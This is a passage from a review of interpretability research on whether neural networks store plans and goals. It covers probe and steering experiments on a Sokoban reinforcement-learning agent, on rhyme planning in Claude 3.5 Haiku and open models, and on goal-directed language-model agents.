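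Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square, if any did, and other probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board. The predicted directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the paths came closer to what it later did. In some levels the network first formed a short path for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short path turned out to be blocked.

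To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. The network normally took the short way. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long way. They counted a success if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar size:

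| Layer edited | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sent the player the long way about 30 per cent of the time, though the rate varied greatly from one set of vectors to another. A disturbance alone can therefore produce some apparent successes, but it doesn't explain a rate of nearly 99 per cent. The edits changed the plan but not the goal, since the network still tried to get every box onto a target.

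Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design stores its plans. Taufeeque and others had found in 2024 that the network often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. In the 2025 study, the researchers inspected all 96 channels instead of using probes. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing what a random 37 of the path channels had stored cut it by 41.3 per cent.

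When researchers edited the box channels, the network switched to the move they had chosen in 86.3 per cent of cases. Editing the channels that record the player's own path worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Editing with probes worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player's path. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

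A simplified case shows how the network extends a plan. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor must move right to reach its target on square 8. The network first marks "right" on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 7, because it is next to the target. Its weights then pass each mark on to the neighbouring square. The first round marks squares 2 and 6, the second marks 3 and 5, and the third marks 4, where the two halves meet. If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative value there, and the same weights pass it back along the path and erase the marks. Other weights make the directions at a square suppress one another, so that only the strongest stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed these weights in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

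### Is there a separate planner?

The Sokoban network compares possible paths and settles on one, so it has a planner. The channels that store the plan also help extend it, and the weights that connect them prune paths and choose between them, so no separate part reads a finished plan. Shea's preference for not dividing a system into producers and consumers seems right here, since each path channel is both. There is also no homunculus, because each weight only passes a value to a neighbouring square or channel.

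The last step is easier to separate. A few channels pick out the next move at the player's square, a few more spread it across the board, and the final layers turn it into an action. Editing these channels produced the desired move about 99 per cent of the time. But they are close to triggers, since each goes with one move, so their higher success rate doesn't make them better candidates for a goal or plan. An experimenter who looked only for the most effective edit would find these channels and miss the planning.

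The network's targets, by contrast, lead to different pushes on different boards. Bush and colleagues also show that it revises its plans when walls appear or disappear. By multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, which a stored table of moves for familiar boards could not do.

The researchers conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, with the strength of a path serving as a measure of its value. This is persuasive about the search, but the objective is only partly explicit. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet the path channels don't record a path's length. The network prefers short paths because their two halves usually meet first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The network stores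 where the targets are, but its preference for short paths exists only in how its search runs, like the chess program's tendency to bring out its queen.

### A word chosen before the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. It answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

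The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment and many of which are easy to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead.

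In 25 other poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the planned word in 70 per cent of cases. With "green" added, a poem about moonlight continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and one about rain continued "And all the world is wet and green". The same edit produced different lines that suited their poems, so the state passes Ward's test. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the state may stand for the animal as well as the word.

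A disturbed habit could explain a strange last word in these lines, but not the wording that leads up to it. The results are still limited. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they didn't show that the model compares "rabbit" with "habit" by trying out a line for each. Both words are active, and a learned tendency to write "like a" before animals could account for much of the rest of the line. The state needs a consumer that can fit a line to a word, but not necessarily a planner like the one in the Sokoban network.

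### Other models, other routes

Several studies in 2026 tried to find the same mechanism in models whose weights are public. They had to distinguish two ways a model can make a rhyme. It can choose a rhyme at the line break and write towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do, or it can look back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs to. Changing the activations at that last word would change the rhyme in both cases, because it is much like giving the model a different first line.

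In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they averaged the activations for lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They used whichever layer and position worked best for each model, and the position could be the last word or the line break. They conclude that planning is universal in such models.

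Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions. They copied activations from a run with a different first line, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. When they replaced the activations in every layer at once, the results for some of the larger models were:

| Model | Edit at last word of first line | Edit at line break |
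|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. The others kept relying on the first line's last word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. To check whether any disturbance at the last word would produce the new rhyme, Ma and Rui also inserted zeros or activations from a sentence about the weather. These produced it rarely, if at all. They acknowledge that further tests are needed to show whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the state at the line break, or whether the state matters only when someone inserts it.

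A state at the line break might still affect only the last word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count a state as a plan only if it also leads the model to write words that prepare for the planned one. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models better, while boosting random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right article was the more common "a".

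The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate steps, including features for saying "a" or "an", rather than directly, which would have been the simplest fixed route. When Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, the effect was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen call this mechanism simple planning. A learned link from each noun to its article would be enough to produce it, without a planner that compares courses of action. The behaviour also has little room to vary, since a noun normally has one correct article.

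Their couplet experiment fits the disturbance reading better. They suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The words in between changed too, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old words had. The edit changed the line without making the model write towards the new ending. In a few couplets, though, larger models had features that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

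Maar and colleagues found more preparation. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what was left. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The middle of the second line therefore leads towards the rhyme, but a model could have written it that way by using the first line as it wrote, without storing a choice at the line break. The two studies are therefore compatible if "planning" covers both mechanisms, only one of which involves a separate stored goal.

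In still smaller models, the effective state may come just before the output. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, suppressed one group of rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and added a feature for "around". At the final token of the prompt, this raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent. The same edit had no such effect at earlier tokens. Attention heads helped carry the choice to the output. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result, but reported in a corrected version in July 2026 that the line break has no causal effect in these models. Only the rhyme word was left to write when the state took effect, so it could not influence the rest of the line, and it looks more like a fixed route to the output than a plan.

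### From rhymes to agents

An agent has to pursue a goal over many actions, so it offers a better test of stored goals than a single line of verse. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. It always collected a key when it needed one to open a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. If the model has an internal goal of reaching the square, that goal competes with a tendency to approach things that look like goals.

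Using probes, Arghal and colleagues found a rough map in the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The activations held more of the map and the longer plans before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. This is consistent with a planner that works partly through the written reasoning, but *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about the future may be there because it helps with the present prediction.

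The layer where a state is easiest to read may be the wrong layer for changing it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports an example involving a model's representation of what the sender of a message wants. Some senders wanted recognition, but the model often gave them unrequested feedback instead. A probe read the sender's intention best at layer 24, but steering there with a difference of averages failed, and stronger steering tended to make the model ignore the intention more. Steering along the probe's direction at layer 30 raised the share of replies that respected the intention from 65 to 98 per cent. This share rose steadily as the steering got stronger, which suggests that the effect wasn't a random disturbance. It doesn't show that the model adopted the sender's wish as its own goal, because the edit might just suppress a habit of offering feedback.

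*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to tell these readings apart. A model reads a series of moves and tracks a state with a visible part and a hidden part. The experimenter changes only the hidden part, and the next move determines what should follow. If the edit has put the model into a state it can compute with, the model should update that state by the rules of the task. If the edit has only pushed the model towards a certain answer, there is no reason to expect the right update. The equivalent test for an agent would be to change its goal square and then block the way there, as with the delivery robot's locked doors.
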